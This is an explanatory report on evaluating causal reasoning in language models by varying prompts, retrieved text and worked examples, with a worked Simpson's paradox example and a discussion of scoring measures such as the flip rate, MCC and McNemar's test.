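# Testing causal reasoning in language models by varying retrieved text and worked examples

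## What the test tries to tell apart

A large language model is a computer program that answers a question by continuing the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). It picks each token according to how likely it is to follow everything before it. Many of the questions people ask these programs are causal, such as whether a drug will cure a headache, why sales fell, or what a ban on cigarettes would do. The programs often answer correctly, but researchers disagree about what the correct answers are based on. One way to find out is to change the text supplied with the question and see how the answer changes.

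### What a model has to go on

Everything a model uses to answer a question is in either its weights or its prompt. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts a very large body of text well. They normally stay fixed after training, and they contain anything the model has retained from that text. The prompt is the text someone gives the model when asking, including the question, any instructions and any material meant to help. In *Beyond the Parameters*, a survey of ways to enrich prompts, Bansal and Agarwal (2026) count retrieved text as a separate source, though it also reaches the model through the prompt.

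Retrieved text comes from retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An engineer cuts a collection of documents into short chunks and indexes them. For each question, a search program finds the few chunks that match it best and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers using both the question and the chunks. The program matches by shared words or similar meaning, so a retrieved passage can be on the right topic but contain nothing about what causes what.

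A prompt can also include worked examples, which are solved questions placed before the real one, and models often do better with them. Researchers call this in-context learning, which *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) describes as conditioning on a few pairs of inputs and labels without changing the model's weights. The word "learning" is loose here, because the examples may convey how to solve the problem or only that the answer should begin with "yes" or "no".

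### Causal graphs and causal questions

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026), a set of test questions for language models, uses the example of the monsoon season, when people buy more umbrellas and there are more traffic jams. The graph has one arrow from the monsoon to umbrella sales and another from the monsoon to traffic jams, but none between sales and jams. The monsoon is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things rise and fall together although neither affects the other. A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. If the monsoon causes traffic jams by flooding the roads, the flooded roads are the mediator, and better drains would weaken the monsoon's effect on traffic.

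In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three kinds. An association question asks what one observation tells us about another. If umbrellas are selling fast today, should a driver expect traffic jams? She should, because brisk sales are a sign of the monsoon. An intervention question asks what would follow from an action. If the city gave umbrellas away in the dry season, would the streets jam? They would not, because umbrellas don't affect traffic. Researchers write an intervention as do(X = x), meaning that someone sets the variable X to the value x from outside, regardless of its usual causes. A counterfactual question asks how a past event would have gone if something had been different. Suppose the shops sold out of umbrellas one wet Monday and the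 streets jammed. Would the streets have been clear if the shops had stayed shut? They would still have jammed, because it would still have rained.

Pearl ranks the kinds in that order and argues that nobody can answer a question of one kind using only information from the kinds below it. For example, nobody can work out what the giveaway would do from records of umbrella sales and traffic alone, however long they are. That takes an experiment, or an assumption about the graph that comes from outside the records. Pearl concluded in 2018 that machine learning systems could not go beyond association because they learned almost entirely from observed data. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), which applies the ranking to language models, notes that people often interpret association as pattern matching.

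### Three routes to the same "yes"

Suppose a model is asked whether smoking causes cancer and answers yes. It could have recalled the answer from training, where the claim occurs in many texts and wordings and has left some trace in the weights. In that case, the prompt need contain only the question. The model could also have copied the answer by matching the words of the question to a retrieved passage containing the sentence "smoking causes lung cancer". Or the prompt might have given only the parts of an argument: smoke carries certain chemicals into the lungs, those chemicals damage cells, and cells with that damage can become tumours. The model would then have to combine these steps to reach "yes". This is causal computation, which means deriving the answer from the stated causal structure and evidence, by whatever internal process.

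The answer is the same word in all three cases. An experiment by Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, gives an idea of how little machinery that word requires. They took the causal entries in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and wrote each out as a sentence in five wordings. They added the same sentences with cause and effect swapped, as false examples. They then used a language model to turn every sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. To judge a new causal claim, they looked up the nearest sentence in the collection and took over its label. ConceptNet happens to contain "smoking" and "cancer" as a cause and its effect, word for word, and the lookup got that link right in all five wordings. No step in it follows an arrow or considers an intervention. (It was a good deal less reliable on links for which they could not find a matching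 entry.)

Asking more questions about familiar facts doesn't help much to distinguish reasoning from recall, because a model that only recalls will still get a high score. An explanation from the model is weak evidence too, since explanations of why smoking causes cancer are also common in training text. Wrong answers are ambiguous because a model may represent the right causal direction in its internal activity and still output the wrong word, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports.

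There is some evidence that recall and copying are different processes inside a model. *ReDeEP* (2024), a study of why models with retrieved text still produce unsupported statements, distinguishes components that carry material over from the prompt from components that add stored knowledge. The researchers added noise to the first group and amplified the second, then did the same to other components for comparison. They traced the unsupported statements to stored knowledge having too much influence and to copied material getting lost while the model wrote its answer. The study was about faithfulness to a source, not causal questions. It also doesn't give a detector for copying in the sense used here, because a model that derives an answer from premises in the prompt also has to fetch those premises.

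### The causal parrots hypothesis

Language models correctly answer many questions about interventions, although Pearl's ranking seems to imply that they can't, because they only observe text and never act on it. Zečević and colleagues proposed that models can answer these questions because the text already contains causal conclusions that people have reached.

Zečević and colleagues use altitude and temperature as an example. Someone could measure both at many places and infer, with suitable assumptions, that going higher makes it colder. Someone else could read the same fact in Wikipedia. The researchers reserve the word "understanding" for what the first person gets from the measurements, and call what the second person gets from reading "knowing".

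The idea can be made precise with structural causal models, each of which is a causal graph together with equations that fix the value of each variable from its causes. A model M2 is "meta" with respect to a model M1 when observing M2 is enough to answer questions about interventions in M1. For example, M1 might describe the atmosphere, with altitude and temperature as its variables. The variables of M2 would be statements about M1, such as the sentence that altitude affects temperature. Training text contains correlations between statements of causal facts, and between those statements and the questions people ask about them. The conjecture is that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training text and training rewards giving that fact in reply to that question. Such a language model would repeat causal claims like a parrot,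 including the false ones in its training text, which would explain why it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

Zečević and colleagues do not claim to have proved that models recite causal facts from their training text. A proof would have to identify the process that put those facts in the text, show that reciting them is the best reply under the training objective, and show that models do recite them. The researchers considered the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, tested only the third, and wrote that they could not give a definitive answer. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) later supplied some of the missing evidence by counting causal statements in two open training datasets, Dolma and ROOTS. Correct causal relations appeared more often than incorrect ones. Recall would therefore work as a strategy, but the count doesn't show that any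 model relies on it.

Some of the results in *Causal Parrots* fit the hypothesis poorly. One set of questions used short causal chains with invented names, "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". Without worked examples, GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, got all six right. It got four of five right on chains about rising temperatures, melting poles and rising seas, some of which had an unrelated event swapped in. GPT-4 could hardly have recalled the answers to the first set, since the names were invented. The older GPT-3 got none of those six right. The samples are tiny, and matching names within the prompt might explain part of GPT-4's success, but the results suggest it was doing something other than reciting. All the models in the study are now several generations old.

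The paper's subtitle, which says models "may talk causality but are not causal", is stronger than its evidence. One argument for it is a theorem that formalises Pearl's ranking, according to which observations alone cannot determine causal conclusions. But the theorem applies when no causal assumptions are available, and a prompt can supply them. It does not rule out a model working out what follows from a causal graph described in the prompt. Discovering a causal relation from data is a different and usually harder task. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) summarises research from 2023 as finding that models could identify known relations from memory but could not infer new ones from statistical evidence.

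### Level-1 and level-2 reasoning

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between two levels of causal reasoning, inspired by Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Level-1 reasoning retrieves causal knowledge "embedded in model parameters and contextual information". It is fast and suits simple cause-and-effect relations. Level-2 reasoning, which is typically slower, uses "sophisticated reasoning mechanisms" together with stored knowledge and the context to deduce causal knowledge, including knowledge new to the model. Chi and colleagues add that level 2 is not always the better choice.

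Chi and colleagues' levels rank the ways a model can answer a question. They are easy to confuse with Pearl's levels, which rank the questions themselves. For example, whether smoking causes cancer is a question about an intervention, but a model can answer it by level-1 retrieval.

Level 1 covers both recall from the weights and copying from the context. That is reasonable if the aim is to say what falls short of deduction, but a test that varies the prompt needs to separate the two because they respond to different changes. Removing a passage should affect a model that copies from it but not one that recalls the answer. Level 2 is hard to test for a different reason, which is that "sophisticated" doesn't specify what an experimenter should observe. The definitions are also narrow in scope. Chi and colleagues consider only questions about a single cause and a single effect, expressed in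 words rather than quantities. They exclude mediators, so a chain in which a monsoon floods roads and the flooding causes traffic jams would not qualify.

They concluded that the models of the time were capable of level 1 only. Their evidence was that the models scored lower on CausalProbe-2024, a set of questions built from news that appeared after the models' training data ended. They also argued from how models generate text. Each token depends on the tokens before it, but a sentence can mention an effect before its cause, so the order of words is a poor guide to the order of causes. This argument seems right, but it establishes only that predicting the next token doesn't guarantee causal reasoning, not that a program trained this way cannot do it.

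### Two meanings of "shortcut"

The word "shortcut" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. In the older one, a shortcut is a rule that scores well on a standard test but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach because it relies on the grass. This report calls a feature that helps in this unintended way a surface cue, whether it is in the wording, order or numbers.

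Causal questions can have surface cues too. Wang and colleagues ask whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the answer is no. If every question phrased this way came from a confounder graph, the answer would always be no, and a model could get them all right from the phrasing alone. They therefore added questions with the same phrasing whose answer is yes, such as whether more typing practice will raise typing speed during city budget week.

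In *Probing Causality Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2024) use "shortcut" for help that the experimenter deliberately puts into the prompt, through retrieved passages and worked examples, to see whether the model can use it. This report calls such help a "supplied shortcut". A good score is suspect when the model could have relied on a surface cue, whereas the experimenter wants a supplied shortcut to improve the score. However, a model given a supplied shortcut can also improve by copying. The same prompt can contain both surface cues and supplied shortcuts. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* describes experiments that planted surface cues in prompts and found that models tended to pick them up with no change to their weights.

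### Why change the prompt

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always in the other two corners. Rules based on shape, size or position would all classify these pictures correctly, so testing the network on more pictures of the same kind can't show which rule it follows. When the experimenters moved the shapes to new positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by position.

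To run the tests in this literature, an experimenter asks a model a causal question, changes one thing in the prompt, and asks again. Removing a passage should make the model lose the answer if it was copying from that passage, but not if it was recalling the answer. If the experimenter replaces smoking and cancer with invented names, a stored claim about smoking does not help the model. If the experimenter reverses an arrow in the premises, and no sentence in the prompt states the new conclusion, a model that computes from the premises should change its answer wherever the new graph requires it. It should keep its answer when only the wording changes. No single change separates recall, copying and causal computation, so the experimenter needs several, and must predict the result of each before seeing the answers.

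## Writing down the predictions and choosing the measures

The predictions are easiest to write down for a problem small enough to solve by hand. The invented problem used here asks whether an antibiotic helps people with pneumonia. This topic gives a model something familiar to recall, and the right answer depends on a single sentence about what causes what.

### One set of numbers, two answers

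A hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients, half with severe cases and half with mild ones. Doctors gave an antibiotic to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 50% of those who got it recovered, compared with 30% of those who didn't. Among mild patients, the recovery rates were 90% with it and 70% without it.

| | Given the antibiotic | Of these, recovered | Not given it | Of these, recovered |
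|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All patients | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

The prompt contains the first two rows of this table but not the last. It also contains two sentences about causes. The first, the graph sentence, is "How severe the illness was affected who got the antibiotic." The second is "Nothing else affected more than one of severity, treatment and recovery." The question is whether more patients would recover if everyone got the antibiotic than if nobody did.

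The pooled rates in the last row suggest not, since 58% of treated patients recovered and 62% of untreated ones. But most of the treated patients were severe cases and most of the untreated ones were mild, so the comparison is unfair. The remedy is to take the recovery rate at each level of severity and weight it by that level's share of all patients:

P(recovery | do(antibiotic)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

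P(recovery | do(no antibiotic)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%

The antibiotic therefore raises recovery by 20 points, and the answer is yes. Statisticians call this calculation adjusting for severity, and they call a reversal between the pooled and separate figures Simpson's paradox.

If the graph sentence is instead "The antibiotic affected how severe the illness became," every number stays the same, but severity is now a mediator. Nothing affected both treatment and recovery, so the treated and untreated patients were comparable to begin with. The pooled rates therefore give the total effect, which is 58 − 62 = −4 points, and the answer is no. The antibiotic still adds 20 points to the recovery rate at each level of severity. However, it also raises the share of severe cases from 20% to 80%, and the recovery rate is 40 points lower for severe cases. This shift lowers overall recovery by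 0.6 × 40 = 24 points, which is more than the 20 gained.

Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains such flips with a theorem. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, provided the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The original antibiotic problem meets that condition, but the edited one does not. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, adjusting for a single third variable gives the right answer if that variable is not an effect of the treatment and blocks every path between the treatment and the outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment.

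Timing alone doesn't determine whether the pooled figures are correct. Pearl describes a graph in which they are correct even though the third variable may come before the treatment, because separate hidden factors link that variable to the treatment and to the outcome. The second sentence in the prompt is meant to exclude such cases. In *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, Arah (2008) draws several graphs of birth weight, current weight and blood pressure that could all have produced the same correlations. Whether to adjust for current weight depends on which graph is true.

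If a test used only the original version of the antibiotic problem, a model could pass for the wrong reason, by always favoring the subgroup results when they disagree with the total. This is standard textbook advice, and it would also give the right answers on the Simpson's paradox datasets in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of statistical pitfalls, where a drug looks beneficial overall but is harmful in every age group. The same rule gives the wrong answer when the problem is changed so that the antibiotic affects severity.

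### What each route predicts

Recall, copying and causal computation all lead to "yes" on the original prompt. Recall does so because antibiotics are a familiar treatment for pneumonia, copying because both rows of figures show a higher recovery rate with the antibiotic, and causal computation because 70% is more than 50%. The table below lists the predicted answer for each route after one change to that prompt. An asterisk marks a prediction that another route shares.

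| Change to the original prompt | Recall | Copying | Causal computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the variables with symbols | No fixed answer | Yes* | Yes* |
| Change the graph sentence, so that the antibiotic affects severity | Yes* | Yes* | No |
| Delete the graph sentence | Yes* | Yes* | Cannot tell |
| Add a passage reporting only the pooled association | Yes* | No | Yes* |
| Add an irrelevant passage | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
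| Add a similar worked example that has the other graph and the answer "no" | Yes* | No | Yes* |

Two of these changes, tested separately, are enough to distinguish all three routes. The first prompt changes the graph sentence, and the second keeps the original graph and adds the pooled passage. Recall predicts "yes" for both. Copying predicts "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, and causal computation predicts "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. The second prompt has to keep the original graph because, with the changed graph, copying and causal computation would both predict "no".

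The copying column depends on a guess about which text a copying model would match. The original prompt has no sentence that answers the question, so the best match is the figures. The pooled passage might contain the sentence "patients given the antibiotic recovered less often", which is much closer to the question's wording than the figures are. An experimenter has to commit to such guesses in advance, because almost any answer matches something in a long prompt. Pooled figures have misled a model in at least one case. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), a small trained model took the direction of an effect from observational records in its context when the true effect was in the opposite direction.

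The result of deleting the graph sentence is harder to interpret than it appears from the table. Without that sentence, the question strictly has no answer. Pearl says that a table much like this one supports no causal interpretation without further assumptions. But a sensible reader would assume that doctors treat sicker patients more often, and would answer "yes". A model that did the same would be using causal knowledge well, yet its answer would look like recall. The experimenter can reduce this problem by renaming the variables before deleting the sentence, and should also offer "cannot tell" as an answer whether or not the variables are renamed.

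In CausalFlip, Wang and colleagues ran a test similar to the one in the worked-example row, but put the misleading example into training instead of the prompt. They wrote pairs of questions about the same events, with similar wording and opposite answers, then trained a three-billion-parameter model on one question from each pair and tested it on the other. A model that matched each test question to its partner would give the partner's answer and be wrong nearly every time. After training on answers alone, the model got 52% right on the confounder questions, 64% on the chains and 66% on the colliders (questions in which two causes share an effect). It seems more likely that the model learned little from the answers than that it relied on similarity of meaning, since its scores were almost the same before this training. Wang and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that it did rely on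 similarity, but that should have produced scores far below 50%. When the training also included written reasoning steps, the confounder score rose to 89%.

### Invariance and directed response

The causal computation column combines two requirements. M(p) is the model's answer to a prompt p, and A(p) is the answer that follows from the causal structure and evidence in p. An edit e turns p into a new prompt e(p).

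- **Invariance:** if e leaves the causal problem unchanged, then M(e(p)) = M(p).
- **Directed response:** if e changes the right answer, then M(e(p)) = A(e(p)).

Renaming the variables and adding an irrelevant passage test invariance, and changing the graph sentence tests directed response. A model can easily meet either requirement without meeting the other. For example, a model that always answers "yes" will pass every invariance test, and one that changes its answer after any edit will pass every directed test on yes/no questions it first answered correctly.

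The predictions that an output should stay the same (invariance) or should not move in a given direction both come from software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought them to language models in a method called CheckList. For example, changing the name of a city in a message to an airline should not change whether a program rates the message as positive or negative, but a commercial program from Google changed its rating in 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive, but it did in 34.6% of cases with the same program. These tests need no answer key because they compare two outputs of the program. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the approach to in-context learning. For causal questions, *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) states invariance as a formal condition, under which anything reasoning only from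 the causal model must give the same answer when symbols replace the variable names.

Some edits change the causal problem but not its answer. If 55% of treated severe patients recovered instead of 50%, the antibiotic would raise recovery by 22.5 points and the answer would still be "yes". In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) made edits of this kind to logic puzzles, such as moving a book from the right of another to its left, and used a solver to check that the final answer stayed the same. A model that fails after such an edit may have reasoned correctly from the old premises and made a mistake with the new ones, so its failure shows something different from a failure after renaming.

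An experimenter must also choose the edits without looking at the model's answers, or the test will favour one result. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) shows how to do this for puzzles made of sentences such as "Every u is a v". A program uses only the puzzle's structure to find a link that is needed to connect the start of a chain to its end. It then rewrites the one sentence that states this link so that the correct answer flips.

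In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) measured directed response on questions from Corr2Cause, a benchmark that lists which variables are correlated or independent and asks whether a causal claim follows. Usually several causal graphs fit the list, and the claim counts as true only if it holds in all of them. The model first wrote a summary of those graphs, then used it to judge the claim. To test whether the judgment depended on the summary, they hid the original list and substituted a valid summary under which the opposite answer was correct. The model switched to the new answer in 90% of cases.

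That is strong evidence that the model used the graph, but weaker evidence of causal computation, because some claims in the benchmark need little more than a lookup. To check whether A is a direct cause of B, for instance, the model only has to look for an arrow from A to B in the summary. Other claims, such as that two variables have a common effect, require combining arrows. The test also starts from a finished graph. When the researchers replaced the model's own summaries with correct ones, most of its remaining errors disappeared, which suggests that building the graph was the harder part.

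### Edits as interventions on the model

Comparing a model's scores on confounder questions and mediator questions is an observational study, so any difference in length, topic or difficulty between the two sets could explain a gap in scores. An experimenter can instead edit one sentence of a prompt and ask the question again, which is an experiment. In Pearl's notation, the experimenter sets do(graph sentence = new version) and records any change in the answer.

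*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes two paths by which the numbers in an arithmetic word problem can affect a model's answer. In one problem, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, and the model must work out how many he will have. On the legitimate path, the numbers determine the correct sum and the model responds to that sum. On the other path, the model responds to the particular numbers, perhaps because they were common in its training text.

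The researchers separated the paths with two kinds of edit. Changing 12 and 13 to 20 and 30 changes the sum, so both paths are open. The average change in the model's answers after such edits is the total effect, and a large total effect means the model is sensitive to the problem. Changing 12 and 13 to 10 and 15 keeps the sum at 25, so only the illegitimate path is open. The average change after these edits is the direct effect, and a small direct effect means the model is robust. They did the same with the wording.

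They tested thirteen models, all now very old. Most of the smaller ones changed their answers about as often when the sum stayed the same as when it changed. The best, OpenAI's Davinci-003, had a direct effect of only 0.17 on problems with two numbers, meaning it changed its answer after 17% of the edits that should have made no difference. On problems with three numbers, the figure was 0.87. A model can therefore look robust on simple problems and lose almost all of that robustness when the problem has one more step, so the antibiotic problem should have harder variants too.

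The measure Stolfo and colleagues used counts any change of answer, including a change from one wrong number to another. A model that made a new guess each time would therefore have a large total effect. Its direct effect would also be large, so a reader needs both figures. They also tracked how much probability the model gave to the correct number, which helps with this problem.

The graph sentence needs the same comparison, because reversing its meaning also changes its words. The experimenter needs a second edit that changes about as many words but keeps the meaning, such as "Whether a patient got the antibiotic depended on how ill they were." Suppose a model changes its answer in 60% of cases when the meaning reverses and in 55% when only the wording changes. Most of that 60% is probably a reaction to new words, so the figure alone would overstate the model's causal reasoning.

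### Double counterfactual consistency

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a test that needs no answer key for the altered questions. The model answers a question, makes up a change to it and answers the changed question. It then makes up a second change that undoes the first, and answers again. The third question should be the same as the first, so the two answers should match. In their notation, T = 0 is the original state, T = 1 is the altered state, Z is the rest of the question and Ŷ is the model's answer:

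Ŷ(T = 0, Z) → do(T = 1) → Ŷ(T = 1, Z) → do(T = 0) → Ŷ′(T = 0, Z)

A question scores 1 if Ŷ(0, Z) = Ŷ′(0, Z) and 0 otherwise, and a model's double counterfactual consistency is its average score. The model usually writes all three steps in one response, after a few worked examples that show the format.

Lin and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most of the models were more accurate than consistent. On CruxEval, which asks what short computer programs do, they were generally more consistent than accurate. Accuracy and consistency were both low on MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised much of GSM8K, so their accuracy there overstates how well they reason.

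Another possible explanation is that the models had trouble writing the second change. In one problem, Pamela uses an ounce of sunscreen an hour and needs four bottles. A Qwen model changed the problem to have her apply it every two hours, and correctly answered two bottles. To undo this, it had her apply sunscreen every hour again but also doubled the size of the bottles, and again answered two. The model scored 0 even though both answers were correct for the questions it had written.

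The score can also be too generous. Lin and colleagues argue that it depends, at least implicitly, on the middle answer being right, but that answer doesn't count towards it. In the antibiotic problem, a model would answer with the original graph sentence, then with the other one, then with the original again. The right answers are "yes", "no" and "yes". A model that recalls that antibiotics help will say "yes" three times and get full marks. The score measures invariance under a round trip, not directed response. An experimenter who knows the correct middle answer can fix this by grading it.

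The first answer is also in the context when the model writes the third, so the model can copy it. Lin and colleagues saw this happen when they used the score as a training reward. After too much training, a small Llama model wrote that the altered rules required a random number, but then gave its original answer of 55. They recommend stopping the training early or, where copying is a greater concern, running the three steps separately. Separate steps would prevent the copying, but a model that always gives the same answer would still pass.

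The test worked better as a filter. The researchers had models try again until the first and third answers agreed, which took 3.97 attempts on average. This raised accuracy for most models on altered versions of GSM8K. On an altered version of CruxEval it helped the Llama models and hurt the others, and on the original GSM8K it added little or nothing beyond the effect of worked examples. Some of the gain may have nothing to do with causal reasoning, because the filter also removes unstable answers, and the baselines (asking directly, with or without two worked examples) had no filter.

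### Scoring the answers

The simplest measure is the **paired accuracy change**, which is accuracy after an edit minus accuracy before it, on the same questions. Because each question is compared with itself, differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. If the edit reverses the right answer, the experimenter has to score the edited version with the new answer key. A model that ignored the graph sentence and always answered "yes" would then score 100% on the original antibiotic problem and 0% on the changed one. Its average would be 50%, the same as for guessing, so it is better to report the two versions separately.

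The **flip rate** is the number of questions on which a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, divided by the total. Thatikonda and colleagues report it because accuracy can stay nearly constant while individual answers change. When they tested Google's Gemma3-27B on a set of logic questions called FOLIO, its accuracy was 81.2% before any edits and 82.1% after two, but individual answers kept changing in both directions. Questions with no further valid edit kept their original answers in the calculation, which also helped keep accuracy steady.

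For a test of directed response, the useful measure is the flip rate in the predicted direction, meaning the share of questions on which the model moves from the old right answer to the new one. This rate needs to be compared with the flip rate after a change of wording only, as in the antibiotic example above. It also needs to be compared with the flip rate when nothing is edited, because models usually pick tokens partly at random. When Sun and colleagues ran one model three times on the same 1,162 questions, its answer varied on 111 of them, or nearly 10%.

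**F1 and MCC.** Many causal tests ask a model to label a claim as correct or incorrect, and a model may simply prefer one label. Four counts describe the results: true positives (TP), where the model says "correct" and is right; false positives (FP), where it says "correct" and is wrong; and true and false negatives (TN and FN), the same for "incorrect". The two measures are:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

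MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose a test has 50 correct claims and 50 incorrect ones, and a model says "correct" every time. Then TP = 50, FP = 50, and the other two counts are 0. F1 is 100/150, or 0.67, even though the model has not distinguished correct claims from incorrect ones. The MCC formula gives 0/0, which is set to 0 by convention. A second model recognises 40 of the 50 correct claims and 30 of the 50 incorrect ones. Its F1 is 0.73, only slightly higher than the first model's, but its MCC is 0.41. On a balanced test, an F1 near 0.67 therefore means little without the MCC or the four counts.

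F1 is more useful than accuracy when the positive label is rare. In the Corr2Cause test that Sun and colleagues used, only 180 of the 1,162 answers are "yes", so a model that always said "no" would be 84.5% accurate but have an F1 of 0 for "yes". Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was 84.8% accurate when it answered directly. Its F1 for "yes" was 0.39, which shows that it found some of the true claims but missed many.

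McNemar's test assesses whether a change in accuracy could be due to chance. It ignores the questions that the model got right both before and after the edit, or wrong both times, because they don't show whether accuracy rose or fell. If the edit made no difference, each of the other questions would be as likely to change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Suppose an experimenter asks 100 questions with and without a retrieved passage:

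| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 60 | 5 |
| Wrong without it | 15 | 20 |

Accuracy rises from 65% to 75%. Of the 20 questions whose results changed, 15 improved and 5 got worse. The chance of a split at least that uneven in 20 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.04, so the passage probably helped. If 45 questions had improved and 35 had got worse, accuracy would also have risen by 10 points, but the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.31. If 40 had gone each way, the test would show no effect, even though the passage had changed 80% of the results. McNemar's test detects only a net gain or loss, so the flip rate is needed to show that a model is unstable.

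Sun and colleagues used the exact form of this test to compare their method with direct answering. Over three runs, their method corrected 141 errors and introduced 62 new ones. They were right to test each run separately, because every run used the same questions, and pooling the counts would treat repeated answers to the same question as independent evidence. The p-values were about 0.000004, 0.22 and 0.001. The method did better than direct answering in every run, but the second run alone could not have ruled out chance.

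## Supplying the answer through retrieved text

The most direct help an experimenter can give a model is a passage that contains the answer. If the model then answers correctly, it has probably used the passage, but it may only have matched some words. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tried to learn more by asking models to judge medical sentences, first with no help and then with different kinds of retrieved text, and comparing the scores.

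### Making false sentences from true ones

The sentences came from CMedCausal, a Chinese dataset that *CHIP2022 Shared Task Overview* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced for a contest. It has 9,153 medical texts and labels for 79,244 relations, or almost nine per text. Some relations are causal, and others are conditional or hypothetical. Contestants had to write programs to find the relations and the things they connect. In the first round, the best of 49 teams had an average F1 of 0.45, so even matching causes to effects in these texts was hard for programs in 2022.

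Zhang and colleagues turned this material into a classification task in which a model judges whether a sentence states its causal relations correctly. They made the false sentences by rearranging the entities (such as diseases and symptoms) in true ones. The table below applies their three ways of doing this to an invented sentence, "Methanol poisoning can cause blindness, and influenza can cause fever."

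| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Swap cause and effect | Blindness can cause methanol poisoning, and fever can cause influenza. |
| Shuffle all the entities | Fever can cause blindness, and methanol poisoning can cause influenza. |
| Exchange the effects of two pairs | Methanol poisoning can cause fever, and influenza can cause blindness. |

All of these sentences contain the same words, so a model can't tell them apart by vocabulary. Swapping reverses the direction within each pair, while exchanging effects matches causes with the wrong effects but keeps their roles. A model could notice one of these errors and miss the other, and an overall score wouldn't show which. *PubMedCausal* (2026), a collection of English biomedical texts for testing programs that extract causal relations, classifies mistakes similarly, counting a reversed relation separately from a correct effect with the wrong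 cause.

### The layers and the prompts

In the first layer, the model saw only the sentence and the instructions. In the next, it also got the original passage behind the sentence. Another layer used a back-translated version of that passage, which means that a program translated it into another language and then back again. This should change the wording and keep the meaning. The last layer supplied text from a disease knowledge graph, a database of linked medical facts, such as which symptoms belong to which disease. (The paper is inconsistent in how it numbers the layers, so it is safer to name them.)

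The model received the extra text through retrieval-augmented generation. The original passage is certain to be relevant, but the knowledge graph covers diseases in general, so the search has to find entries relevant to the particular sentence. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of 50 knowledge passages and found that only 31 clearly helped, though with so few passages the true share could be anywhere from about 48% to 74%. A low score in this layer could therefore mean that the model reasoned badly or that the search found nothing useful.

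The simple version of the prompt asked for a judgment, and the advanced version added fuller instructions, hints about possible errors and a request for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues call this in-context learning, a term that usually refers to solved examples, but their prompts did not include any. The hints also supply a shortcut, because a model told to look for reversed causes needs less understanding to find one.

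Retrieval can also supply solved examples. *Retrieval Augmented Generation based Large Language Models for Causality Mining* (2025) describes a program that takes a sentence such as "fever is caused by flu", finds solved sentences with nearly the same connecting phrase, and puts up to ten of them in the prompt. These examples show the model how to do the task, whereas Zhang and colleagues' passages gave it facts about the case.

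### GPT-4's scores

The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for GPT-4, the best-known model in the study. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Type of false sentence | No help | Original passage | Back-translated passage | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect swapped | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| All entities shuffled | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
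| Effects exchanged between pairs | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

If half the sentences are true and the model makes as many mistakes on true sentences as on false ones, an MCC of 0.33 corresponds to about 67% correct, and 0.71 to about 86%.

The original passage helped GPT-4 a great deal with swaps, quite a lot with shuffles and not at all with exchanged effects. The last result is odd because the passage states the correct pairs. GPT-4 may have checked only whether the names in the sentence appeared in the same order in the passage, not which cause went with which effect. If a passage mentions methanol poisoning, blindness, influenza and fever in that order, a sentence pairing methanol poisoning with fever would pass this check. The check would catch most swaps but miss many exchanges. GPT-4 might also have understood the passage but mixed up the pairs, which is easy to do in a text with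 nine relations.

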